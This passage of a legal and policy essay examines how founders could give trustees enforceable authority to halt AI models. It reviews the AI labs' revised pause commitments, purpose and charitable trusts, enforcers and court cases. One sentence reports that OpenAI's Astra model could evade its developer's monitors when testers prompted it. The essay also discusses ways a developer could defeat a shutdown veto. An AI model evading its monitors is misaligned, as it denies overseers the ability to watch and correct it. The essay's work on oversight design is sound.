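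The founders can combine several clauses. They could require the trustees to halt any model that fails a current test, which protects against timid trustees, and allow them to halt other models that endanger the public, which covers harms that nobody foresaw. They could also include both the recital and the forbidden grounds. But someone has to keep the test current, and whoever does so can weaken it. The American kill-switch proposals that Frazier criticises have not yet reached this level of detail.

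### How Anthropic rewrote its conditions

AI companies have been drafting such clauses for themselves since 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements these policies share. The policies are voluntary and the companies can rewrite them, so they are not founding documents in the legal sense, but they do show how well conditions set down in writing work when applied to real models.

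Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability levels and the protections required at each. A passage quoted by PC Gamer required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

Anthropic changed its tests first. In October 2024 it stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Staff had already replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with ones they considered stronger, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first, as Anthropic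 (2026) disclosed in a review of the policy's first year.

This moved the policy from a rule towards a standard, which takes more judgment to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one threshold, for a model's ability to do AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Even a threshold with numbers proved ambiguous. Version 3.0 of the policy, issued that month, referred to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified it within six weeks.

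Version 3.0 also changed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development of a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Otherwise, the policy allows a pause but does not require one. Version 3.1 states explicitly that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

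Anthropic's reason was that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

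The argument about competitors is serious, and a promise that a company will not keep protects nobody. But competitors existed in 2023 too, and the company could have made its original promise conditional on their behaviour. The company also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. A founder who expects holders to take rivals into account should say so at the start and name someone else to judge the facts.

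### How OpenAI rewrote its conditions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, did not allow the release of any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The 2025 version that replaced it allowed OpenAI to release a "high" risk model with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in how the framework operated.

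OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also said the company could relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit what its own precautions could achieve. The company would have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the provision narrower than Fortune's description suggests, which was that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival already had.

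If a model reached the Critical level, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. This rule is less firm than it looks because OpenAI would write the standard for ending the halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

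On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Part of the reason was the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

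OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the added protections, including stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's reasoning. It also discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

OpenAI therefore halted some development but not all. This satisfied the framework only if the new controls met the "Critical standard", which the framework had not specified. The written condition had some effect. The company delayed valuable work at what it called great cost, and it might have delayed less if it had never published a threshold. But OpenAI decided how much to stop and when it had done enough.

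OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI explained that it needed a broader approach, covering alignment, monitoring and security throughout training.

Both companies have since moved towards requiring an argument. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic calls for "strong" arguments that risk is contained, having found lists of specific controls "overly rigid". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as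 a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A founder could borrow this idea and require training to stop unless the holders accept the developer's written case for continuing. If the holders did nothing, training would stop. Their successors would still decide what counts as a persuasive case, and Anthropic concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

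### Measuring benefit to humanity

The purpose behind these conditions is usually much vaguer than the conditions themselves. OpenAI aims to benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic has a similar aim. OpenAI has also reworded its mission over the years. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report on Anthropic's plan to sell shares, cites experts who think the company's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit.

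Nobody has a measure of benefit to humanity comparable to a company's quarterly profit. Measuring it would require comparing the world with a model to the world without it, and deciding how to weigh a cured patient against a lost job. The benefit of a halt is even harder to measure, because it may mainly be a disaster that never happens. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. She also described a Silicon Valley "bubble" whose members sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity. Such people could find a benefit in almost any release.

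Harm is somewhat easier to define. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A founder could make preventing such harm the purpose of a shutdown authority and leave others to consider the benefits of AI. The holders would then not have to weigh a speculative risk against the convenience of millions of users, a comparison that would usually favour letting the model run. But they might halt a very useful system over a remote danger, so the founder would also need to specify how likely the harm must be to justify a halt.

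Even a vague purpose can change what directors are free to consider. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but the price was so high that refusing the offer would have breached their duties to shareholders. A public benefit charter could have required them to consider more than the price. By analogy, directors with such a charter have a better answer to shareholders who object to an expensive halt.

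Courts can also examine how directors reached a decision without measuring its results. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations generally protects directors who balance competing interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it. A judge can ask whether the directors read the safety reports before releasing a model and whether any of them stood to gain from the release. But if they read the reports, had no stake in the outcome and still released a dangerous model, the judge would probably have to accept their decision unless it was plainly irrational.

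## Purpose trusts: holding a power for a purpose instead of a person

Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh its purpose against profit, whereas trustees must follow the terms of their trust. A founder who wants later holders to put the original purpose first might therefore give the shutdown power to trustees. But an ordinary trust exists to benefit people, such as a son who will get his mother's house when he turns twenty-one, and English courts have long refused to enforce most trusts that exist only for a purpose.

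### Why courts rejected purpose trusts

The rule goes back to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), where a will left property to the bishop for "benevolence and liberality". Brown and Iwobi, in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*, quote the judge's test that a trust needs "somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance". Benevolence covers more than charity, so no public official could enforce the trust, and the will named no beneficiary who could make the bishop use the property as it directed. The trust failed and the next of kin took the property.

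The beneficiary principle requires a non-charitable trust to have beneficiaries who can enforce it. Vague aims are a problem even when someone can sue, because it is much harder for a judge to check whether a trustee was generous enough than whether the trustee paid a boy's school fees.

Judges also worried that a purpose trust could last forever, whereas a trust for people ends after they die. The law tries to stop founders from controlling wealth too long after their deaths, so English common law limits the few valid private purpose trusts to a human lifetime plus 21 years. A purpose has no lifetime, so in practice the limit is usually 21 years.

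In *Re Astor* (1952), a trust much closer to what an AI founder might want failed under the beneficiary principle. The trust held shares in the company behind The Observer, a British newspaper (Heape 2008, *Non Charitable Purpose Trusts in the Channel Islands*). Its purposes included "the preservation of the independence and integrity of newspapers", and the judge found them invalid because nobody had the right to enforce them. A trust of shares in an AI developer "to preserve the safety of AI" would probably have failed under the same law, unless a court accepted the aim as charitable.

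Courts allowed a few exceptions, mostly for graves and animals. In 1889 a judge upheld a fifty-year fund for a dead man's horses and hounds. *Re Denley* (1969) is a more useful exception. The judge upheld a trust that provided a sports ground for a company's employees, although its wording described a purpose, because identifiable people would benefit directly or indirectly. A shutdown trust would not easily fit this exception, because it exists to protect everybody rather than an identifiable group.

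### How statutes answered the objections

The legal scholar David Hayton argued that *Morice* requires someone who can enforce the trust, but that this person need not benefit from it. The attorney general already enforces charitable trusts without being a beneficiary. A founder could therefore name a private enforcer for a trust with a non-charitable purpose.

Brown and Iwobi report that other scholars disagree. Lionel Smith thinks that an arrangement without beneficiaries lacks something essential to a trust. Alexandra Braun warns that purpose trusts can create funds that nobody owns and creditors cannot reach. Her objection is weaker for shutdown authority, because a trust that holds only a veto ties up very little wealth. The old worry about control by dead founders is more serious, since a single veto could hold back an enormous company.

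Several legislatures have sided with Hayton. Jersey legislated for purpose trusts in 1996, the Cayman Islands followed in 1997 with the Special Trusts Alternative Regime (STAR), and Scotland passed an Act in 2024. England has kept the old rule. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, the General Assembly last revised the state's provision, section 3556, in August 2025 through *House Bill No. 103*. Many other American states use section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that each state can adopt with changes. The Minnesota Legislature's version is *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*.

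The table compares these provisions with the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020) and Jersey's trusts law (1984) as it stands in 2026. Delaware's time limits come from the Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations*.

| | Permitted purposes | Time limit | Is an enforcer compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, section 3556 | Any declared purpose "not impossible of attainment" | None for shares and other personal property; 110 years for land | No, but a court can appoint one |
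| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | Any valid non-charitable purpose, even one the trustee selects | 21 years | No, but a court can appoint one |
| Cayman STAR | Any lawful purpose that is not contrary to public policy | None | Not for the trust to be valid, but a trustee with no suitable enforcer must go to court within 30 days |
| Jersey | Any lawful purpose, with or without benefit to anyone | None, unless the trust sets one | Yes, the document must provide for one and for replacements |

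A moratorium on dangerous AI systems could last longer than the trust's twenty-one years. What happens when that period ends depends on the state. In Minnesota nobody can enforce the trust any more, so trustees who had kept a model switched off would be free to let it be switched back on. The Illinois General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* ends the trust and distributes its property as the founding document directs or, if the document gives no direction, to the founder if still living. A developer that had founded the trust might then reclaim the veto it had placed there.

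The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes "steward-ownership", in which the people who make a company's decisions do not gain directly from higher profits and can consider its employees and long-term health. Founders have used purpose trusts to pass on such companies, but the restrictions in Section 409 caused problems, and in 2019 Oregon passed a law on "stewardship trusts". This is the closest American precedent for using a purpose trust to control an AI developer, although a steward normally wants the business to keep running.

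In Jersey, if the trust document does not provide for an enforcer, the non-charitable purposes are invalid and the trustees must hold the property for the founder. A developer that regretted giving up a veto would have reason to look for this omission. Heape calls invalidity a drastic and unnecessary result and prefers the Cayman approach, under which the trust survives and the trustee must ask the court to appoint an enforcer. A trustee who knowingly fails to do so commits an offence and faces a fine of $10,000.

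The statutes also allow vaguer aims than the judge in *Morice* did. A STAR trust's founder can give the trustee or anyone else the power to settle what an uncertain purpose means, and if that fails, the court can try to settle it. Founders of a shutdown trust should be wary of giving this power to the trustees, who could redefine "dangerous" a little each year. Under Delaware's wording, a court might find that a trust "to ensure that AI never harms anyone" has an impossible purpose, but trustees could carry out a purpose such as "to halt systems that endanger the public".

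Gillen (2016) explains in *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement* that some Canadian statutes allow certain purpose trusts to take effect only as powers. The trustees may carry out the purpose, but nobody can make them. For shutdown authority, this would give the founder only part of what they need, because the trustees could halt a dangerous system but would be within their rights if they were too timid ever to do so.

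### Putting a shutdown power into the trust

Nobody drafted these statutes with AI in mind, so applying them to shutdown authority requires inferring from their wording and from general trust law. Suppose the four developers in the earlier example create a Delaware purpose trust. They write down the purpose and the conditions for a halt, choose trustees and name an enforcer. They must then give the trustees something to hold.

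A trust normally needs property. If the developers only announce that the trustees "may order a halt", they have given a permission they can later withdraw. That permission may not count as property, since it exists only while the developers are willing to obey. Jersey's law defines purpose broadly enough to include "the exercise of functions", which could cover deciding on halts, but the trustee must still hold some property for that purpose.

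Cayman law is an exception, because its statute covers "a trust of a power, as well as a trust of property". It applies where the holder has a duty to use the power or at least to consider using it. A duty to consider would suit a power that is rarely used. A founder could require the trustees to consider a halt before every major release and to record their reasons, which would give their successors some decisions to learn from. But a Cayman court can only hold the trustees to their duty. To make a developer in California obey the trustees, the founder would still need a charter, a contract or something else that binds the developer.

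#### A special share

Each developer could create one special share and transfer it to the trustees. The company's charter would require the company to stop training or running a system when the holder of that share gives notice, and nobody could change this provision without the holder's consent. Directors who ignored a notice would be breaching the charter, and the trustees could ask a court to stop them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already holds special shares, called Class T stock, but these let it elect directors and do not carry a direct veto over models.

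Delaware is a convenient place for such a share. Its law doesn't limit how long a trust can hold personal property, and it treats an interest in a company as personal property even if the company owns land. If the trustees owned the land under a data centre directly, the 110-year limit would apply.

The obvious way for Heron's developer to defeat the share is to sell the model to a new company in which the trustees hold nothing. The trustees would keep their right to halt the old company, but it would no longer be running Heron. The charter should require the trustees' consent to a merger, a sale of the company's main assets or any transfer of model weights. Even with that requirement, the engineers could resign and build a successor to Heron for someone else.

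#### A contractual veto

The developers could leave their charters unchanged and sign a contract promising to stop when the trustees give notice. A right under a contract is property, so the trustees can hold it and pass it to their successors. A contract is quicker to arrange than a special share, and a single one could cover all four companies.

The promise is hard to enforce if a developer breaks it. Courts usually compensate the other party for its loss, but the trustees lose no money when Heron keeps running. They would need an injunction, a court order to stop Heron, and should have the developers agree in advance that money would not be an adequate remedy. A judge could still hesitate to order the shutdown of a service that hospitals relied on.

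A contract also binds only those who sign it. If Heron moves to another company, the trustees can sue the original developer but may have no claim against the new one, so the contract should forbid any transfer unless the recipient signs too. An American bankruptcy court may also let an insolvent developer abandon the contract, leaving the trustees with a claim for money.

#### A licence

The trustees could own something the developer needs instead of relying on a promise. Heron's developer might transfer its rights in the model to the trust and receive a licence to use it that would end if the trustees ordered a halt. Anyone who ran Heron after that would infringe the trust's rights, including a company that had bought a copy and signed nothing. A licence therefore works better than a contract if Heron moves to another company.

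This arrangement works only if the law recognises rights in the model. Whether copyright protects model weights is uncertain, and a patent or trade secret may cover only part of the system. The developer could also train Heron 4 from scratch without using anything the trust owns. It would then need no licence, and the trustees would control only a model that nobody wants to run. To prevent this, the developer would have to promise to transfer its rights in each new model, which brings back the weaknesses of a contract.

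#### A cryptographic key

A cryptographic key is a secret piece of data that can unlock a file or approve an instruction. Engineers could design Heron to run only if the trustees use their key to sign a new approval every week. The trustees could then halt Heron by not signing. A share, a contract or a licence gives them a right that a court may have to enforce, whereas a key also gives them some of the technical ability to halt Heron.

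The key controls only the systems that check for it. Anyone with an unprotected copy of the weights could remove the check and run Heron elsewhere. Thieves could copy the key, or an official could force the trustees to use it. If the trustees lost the key, Heron would stop for no good reason, which is one argument for dividing a key among several people.

Courts have also been reluctant to treat pure information as property, so a trust that holds only a secret number might be challenged. The trustees could reduce this risk by owning the physical device that stores the key and holding a contractual right to have every Heron model check for the key.

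#### Combining them

A special share and a key would probably be the strongest combination. The share gives the trustees a say over the company's decisions, including any plan to move its models, and the key lets them act before a court can hear the case. The share could also oblige the company to build the check into every new model. Without supporting legislation, though, the trust could not bind a fifth developer that never joined the arrangement.

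The trustees also need their own money for technical advisers and lawyers. If they depended on an annual payment from the developers, they would have to ask Heron's maker to pay for an investigation of Heron. The founders should therefore endow the trust at the start, with fewer restrictions on investment than Albert Barnes imposed.

In Jersey, trustees must preserve and enhance the value of the trust's property so far as is reasonable, unless the trust document provides otherwise. If the trust also held ordinary shares in the developers, a halt could wipe out much of the shares' value, and a cautious trustee might treat this as a reason to do nothing. The document should state that the purpose comes first even if the trust's investments suffer. It would be simpler still for the trust to hold no ordinary shares in the companies it oversees.

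### Charitable or non-charitable form

A founder may be able to avoid the beneficiary principle by creating a charity. Courts enforce charitable trusts even though they have no beneficiaries, and these trusts can last for ever. In return, the founder has to meet three requirements that Gillen sets out: the purposes must be of a kind the law regards as charitable, every one of them must be charitable, and they must benefit the public.

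Preventing a disaster seems clearly to benefit the public, but a charitable purpose must meet a second test. In Canada, as in England, where the rule began, it must also resemble the purposes listed in the preamble to an English statute of 1601 or accepted in later cases that built on it. That list may help a founder worried about AI. Alongside schools and the relief of the poor, it includes the repair of "Seabankes", the walls that keep the sea off the land. A lawyer could argue by analogy that an AI shutdown trust also protects a whole community from a danger that its members cannot hold back alone. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

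The requirement that every purpose be charitable could cause more trouble. The four developers want to prevent mass deaths, but also to make sure that none of them loses business by stopping alone. If the founding document made this second aim a purpose of the trust, the trust might not be a charity. Canadian law also bars charitable trusts from having political purposes, so the trust's purposes could not include campaigning for a worldwide moratorium.

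A non-charitable trust can usually combine the aims of protecting the public, protecting the developers' competitive positions and, subject to the general law, pressing for legislation. It normally lacks a charity's tax advantages, and the 21-year limit applies in states that have adopted section 409. In the United States, however, it may avoid the heavy penalties on charitable foundations that hold large stakes in a business.

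The greater drawback of the non-charitable form is that it lacks public supervision. The attorney general supervises charities, but the founder of a private purpose trust largely decides who can complain. Delaware law allows the founding document to give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. In the Cayman Islands, only enforcers can sue to enforce a STAR trust, and an article on Mondaq notes that these trusts often appeal to people who want to limit what their families know about their wealth. Such privacy would be a problem in a body that can switch off a service used by millions, because outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the public or one of the developers.

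Public supervision sometimes offers little protection, as the attorney general's support for moving the Barnes collection showed. But founders in Delaware can combine it with private oversight. The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* let the founder of a charitable or non-charitable trust name people to enforce it, including people not yet born. They also bar courts from changing either kind of purpose, except in narrow circumstances such as illegality.

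For a single founder whose only aim is public safety, a Delaware charitable trust with private enforcers therefore looks like the better choice, if a court accepts the purpose as charitable and the trust's stake in the developer does not trigger the penalties. The four developers would probably need the non-charitable form, because they also want protection from one another. Their trust document would then have to require the public reporting and outside scrutiny that a charity's regulators might otherwise require.

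## Enforcers: who can take the holders to court

Trustees who hold a shutdown power can ignore its purpose if nobody can take them to court. The attorney general can sue the trustees of a charity, and a purpose trust can have an enforcer, a person with the right, and usually the duty, to sue trustees who depart from the purpose. Cayman law describes the enforcer's role in some detail, so it is a useful model even for founders who set up their trust elsewhere.

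### The enforcer in Cayman law

Under Cayman Islands law, only enforcers can sue to enforce a STAR trust, so even its beneficiaries cannot sue unless they are also enforcers. The main exception is that trustees can enforce one another's duties, and a new trustee can enforce a predecessor's. If trustees held a shutdown power, a minority of them could therefore go to court when the majority refused even to consider a halt.

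A founder can grant standing as a right or as a duty, and an enforcer with only a right may choose not to use it. But the law presumes that every enforcer has a fiduciary duty (a duty to put the trust ahead of their own interests) "to act responsibly with a view to the proper execution of the trust", unless there is evidence that the founder intended otherwise.

Enforcers can read and copy the trust's documents and obtain information from the trustee about how it runs the trust. If the trustee commits a breach, enforcers can pursue both the trustee and third parties on the trust's behalf. The founder can narrow these rights in the terms of appointment, so anyone who uses a standard form should read it closely. The information rights cover only the trust's own papers. An enforcer could see the safety reports that Heron's developer had given to the trustees, but not the test results it had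 kept to itself.

If the enforcer's post falls vacant, a court can fill it, but only if a trustee or another enforcer applies. When a sole enforcer dies, only the trustees can apply, and they have the least to gain from a new enforcer. A developer that had captured the trustees could easily pay their fine for not applying. The founding document could avoid this by naming a reserve enforcer or letting an outside body fill the vacancy.

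Cayman law also makes it an offence for a trustee to accept property into a STAR trust without taking steps to ensure that the founder understands who can enforce it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Legislators evidently worried that founders would not realise how few people could enforce the trust.

### What Cayman enforcers have done

According to Peedom's STEP Journal article *STAR enforcer* (2025), critics have long questioned whether enforcers are effective. Two recent sets of proceedings provide some evidence.

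In *AA v JTC (Cayman)*, a purpose trust held shares in a company, and the trust deed required the trustee to exercise the shareholder rights as the enforcer instructed. The enforcer had decided on an instruction that he considered "momentous", and he asked the Grand Court to approve it before he gave it. Chambers' *STAR Trusts* describes the judgment of 26 April 2024 as the first published decision on the principles for such requests by enforcers.

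The general provision on seeking the court's advice mentions trustees but not enforcers. As JD Supra explains, Justice Kawaley had "little difficulty" in reading it together with another section, which gives enforcers a trustee's right to apply. He then asked the four questions that courts already ask about a trustee's momentous decisions, which Carey Olsen's *Written in the STARs* (2024) sets out:

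- Does the enforcer have the power to do this?
- Has the enforcer genuinely concluded that it would serve the trust or its purposes?
- Would a reasonable enforcer reach the same conclusion?
- Does the enforcer have a conflict of interest that prevents the court from approving it?

The judge was satisfied on all four and approved the decision. Carey Olsen, the enforcer's law firm, reports that he had deliberated carefully, taken legal advice and disclosed anything that might look like a conflict.

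A judge with no knowledge of AI could ask the same questions of trustees planning a halt, and trustees who feared a lawsuit from the developer might welcome the court's approval. But the deed in *AA v JTC* let the enforcer direct the trustee, so he in effect held the power himself rather than policing its use. The founder of a shutdown trust should keep the roles of holder and enforcer separate, since an enforcer who decides on halts cannot also be an independent check on them.

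The G Trust litigation produced five judgments between November 2023 and June 2025. Two brothers ran a family business through a company whose shares were in a Hong Kong trust. One died suddenly, and the other, who controlled the body with the power of appointment, had the shares moved to a STAR trust. The widow challenged the transfer in Hong Kong. She and her two daughters twice asked the court there to put a receiver in charge of the shares, the first time in breach of the Cayman court's confidentiality orders.

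The enforcer, with the support of other beneficiaries, asked the Cayman court to make the widow and her daughters pay everyone's costs personally. The judge refused, but ruled that the trust would not cover their own costs for two of the hearings. The argument about costs then added more than $1 million to the bill. The widow's side had offered to settle. The enforcer thought the offer looked acceptable, and the judge praised this as "rational encouragement" to compromise. The other beneficiaries had ignored the offer, and the judge ordered them to pay half of the widow's side's costs of that argument.

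The evidence doesn't fully support Peedom's conclusion that these decisions should put any doubts about the enforcer's role to rest. In the G Trust litigation, the enforcer appears to have acted sensibly and protected the fund, but the opponents were beneficiaries. Neither case involved an enforcer suing a trustee who had departed from the trust's purpose, which is what a founder would most want an enforcer to do.

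In the G Trust, the transfer threatened to leave the widow with fewer rights, because beneficiaries cannot enforce a STAR trust. Similarly, anyone who can move a shutdown power to a new trust can leave its enforcers without the right to sue. The founding document should forbid such a move without the enforcers' consent.

### Attorneys general

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) explains why attorneys general often supervise American charities weakly. Most assign few or no lawyers to charities, and they are usually elected politicians who gain little from the work. They tend to investigate because of scandals in the press and seldom because of the annual reports that charities file.

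Canada seems to be no better. Gillen looked through many Canadian breach-of-trust cases and found none that the government had brought over a charitable trust, though he did not claim to have searched systematically. England and Wales have a specialist Charity Commission, which keeps a public register and can investigate charities and publish its findings.

The attention two attorneys general have paid to OpenAI suggests that a charity able to switch off a famous AI model would attract more official interest than most charities. The greater risk might then be that an attorney general would intervene for the wrong reasons, as critics believe happened in Pennsylvania in 2002.

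### The Hershey sale

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his company's controlling shares to a charitable trust that funds a boarding school for poor children. By the mid-2000s the trust was worth about $8.8 billion and the school had about 1,700 pupils. More than half of the money was in Hershey stock, so a long decline in the chocolate business could have hurt the school. In July 2002 the Wall Street Journal revealed that the trustees planned to sell control of the company and diversify the trust's investments.

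Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. An earlier investigation by his office had helped interest the trustees in diversifying, but residents and workers in the town of Hershey were furious about the sale, and Fisher opposed it. On 23 August he asked a court to freeze the sale, and on 4 September the judge granted the request.

The trustees met on 17 September to consider the bids. The highest, from the chewing gum company Wrigley, was worth $12.5 billion and came with a promise to keep the local factories open. After ten hours they voted ten to seven to reject every offer. In November Fisher announced that ten trustees would step down, including all seven who had wanted to continue with the sale. By then he had lost the election, despite advertisements claiming that he had saved more than 6,000 jobs.

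Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate what this cost. They predicted how Hershey's share price would have moved each day if it had followed the market, and attributed the rest of the movement to the news. The shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the day the plan became public, and fell from $73.81 to $65.00 on the day after the trustees gave up. After adjusting for the market, they found that the announcement raised the company's value by over 25% and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They also compared Hershey with its competitors and checked how likely such large movements were to occur by chance.

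On these figures, blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust lost roughly $850 million of that, or about $62,000 for each of the company's workers.

The estimate for the trust is more convincing than the researchers' wider claim that society as a whole lost out. They accept that investors may have been hoping for a buyer who would pay too much, which would have benefited the school at the expense of the buyer's shareholders. The study also covers only one company, and share prices do not measure what a town loses when a factory closes.

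Defenders of the intervention cared most about the town. Hershey's former chief executive, Richard Zimmerman, testified that a buyer would probably cut duplicate jobs and close older plants, perhaps starting with the main one in Hershey. The judge found this persuasive, and noted that the trust's income had always covered the school's expenses. August Memmi, a local official, told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that without the company "we lose a piece of our community". The school already had far more money than it was spending, so the pupils may not have felt the $850 million loss. But even without a sale, the company announced layoffs in 2007.

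Fisher argued in court that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not use a trust to injure the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its founder's particular purpose, and that Hershey's deed named only the school. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* calls Fisher's argument novel and his handling of the case outrageous. A founder who wants later holders to keep to a written purpose needs the trustees' view to be right, because under Fisher's view an official could override that purpose whenever voters had a strong interest in something else.

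Pennsylvania's legislature largely sided with Fisher. A law signed that November requires the trustees of a charitable trust to consider how their investment decisions affect the local economy. If they control a public company that the founder gave to the trust, they must also notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control.

The trouble continued under the new trustees. A critic in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity and Children Suffer as Hershey's Board Fends Off Lucrative Merger Bid* accused them of putting the local economy first and of spending $21 million on an insolvent golf course. The Capital Research Center considers the reforms in three later settlements marginal.

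The attorney general's office that fought the Hershey trustees had sided with the trustees in the Barnes case, and it did little to defend the founder's written terms either time. Kurie's *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* compares the Hershey trust with the OpenAI Foundation, both nonprofits that control major companies. The comparison also applies to shutdown authority. If trustees halted Heron and its developer warned of thousands of local redundancies, an attorney general in an election year could go to court on the public's behalf and make much the same case as Fisher.

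### Founders and their estates

Founders care about their own purposes, but courts have often refused to hear lawsuits from them or their families. John Sterling, who died in 1918, left money in trust for buildings at Yale. Some of it paid for the divinity school's quadrangle, and in 1996 the university approved a plan to demolish large parts of the quadrangle. One of Sterling's heirs sued, along with alumni donors and students, in *Russell v. Yale University* (reproduced in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*).

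The Connecticut court accepted that the plaintiffs had acted in good faith, but dismissed the case because none of them had standing. Sterling's will had not reserved a right to enforce the gift, so Sterling himself could not have sued if he had been alive, and neither could his heir. The students had not shown any injury to themselves. A founder can avoid this result by reserving the right to enforce in the founding document.

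In 2001, a New York court reached the opposite conclusion about a founder's estate. R. Brinkley Smithers had promised a hospital $10 million in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment centre, and the hospital bought a separate building for it. Smithers died in January 1994. In March 1995, the hospital announced it would sell the building and move the centre into a hospital ward.

His widow, Adele Smithers, demanded to see the accounts. The hospital disclosed that it had been moving money out of the centre's endowment since before her husband's death. The attorney general made it return nearly $5 million, but in 1998 he agreed to let it sell the building and return only $1 million of the proceeds to the fund. She sued on behalf of the estate, and the attorney general asked the court to dismiss her case. A newly elected successor took her side on appeal, but his office then made its own deal with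 the hospital and argued once more that she had no standing. But under that deal the hospital would devote all the net proceeds to the purposes of the gift, as she had demanded.

In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, Justice Ellerin held that the estate could sue alongside the attorney general. She noted that Adele Smithers's accountants had found the missing money, and that the attorney general had learned from Smithers's court papers that the hospital had closed its detoxification unit. "There is no substitute for a donor", she wrote. The dissent argued that a completed gift permanently ends the interest of the donor and the donor's heirs unless the property is to return to them. The parties settled in 2003, and the hospital agreed to pay nearly $6 million to another nonprofit, which would oversee a freestanding centre, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *N.Y.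 Hospital Settles Case Filed by Donor’s Widow* (2003).

The decision has lasted, within limits. A 2013 ruling published by New York Courts treats the standing of donors and their estates as settled. But in *Rettek v. Ellis Hospital Ex Rel. Ellis Hospital*, a federal appeals court held that a donor's relative must legally represent the estate in order to sue. Estates normally close once the executors have distributed the property. Adele Smithers needed a court to appoint her to represent her husband's estate, and sixty years after a founder's death there may be nobody willing to seek such an appointment.

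The Uniform Trust Code gives the founder of a charitable trust the right to enforce it. The Missouri case of *Hardt v. Vitae Foundation*, also in the CALI collection, shows how narrow this right can be. Two executors gave an anti-abortion charity more than $8 million, mostly for media campaigns, and later complained that it had spent much of the money on administration. The court refused to hear them because the charity was a corporation and the code covers only trusts. Most American charities are corporations, so founders who use that form may not have this right.

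The founder of an AI shutdown trust may also be the wrong person to enforce it. If Heron's developer founds the trust, it has a strong reason to contest a halt and little reason to complain if the trustees fail to order one. Whoever buys the company might also acquire its right to sue. If the trust had four founders, the other three would be willing to report Heron's failings, but they would also profit from an unnecessary halt.

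### People with a special interest

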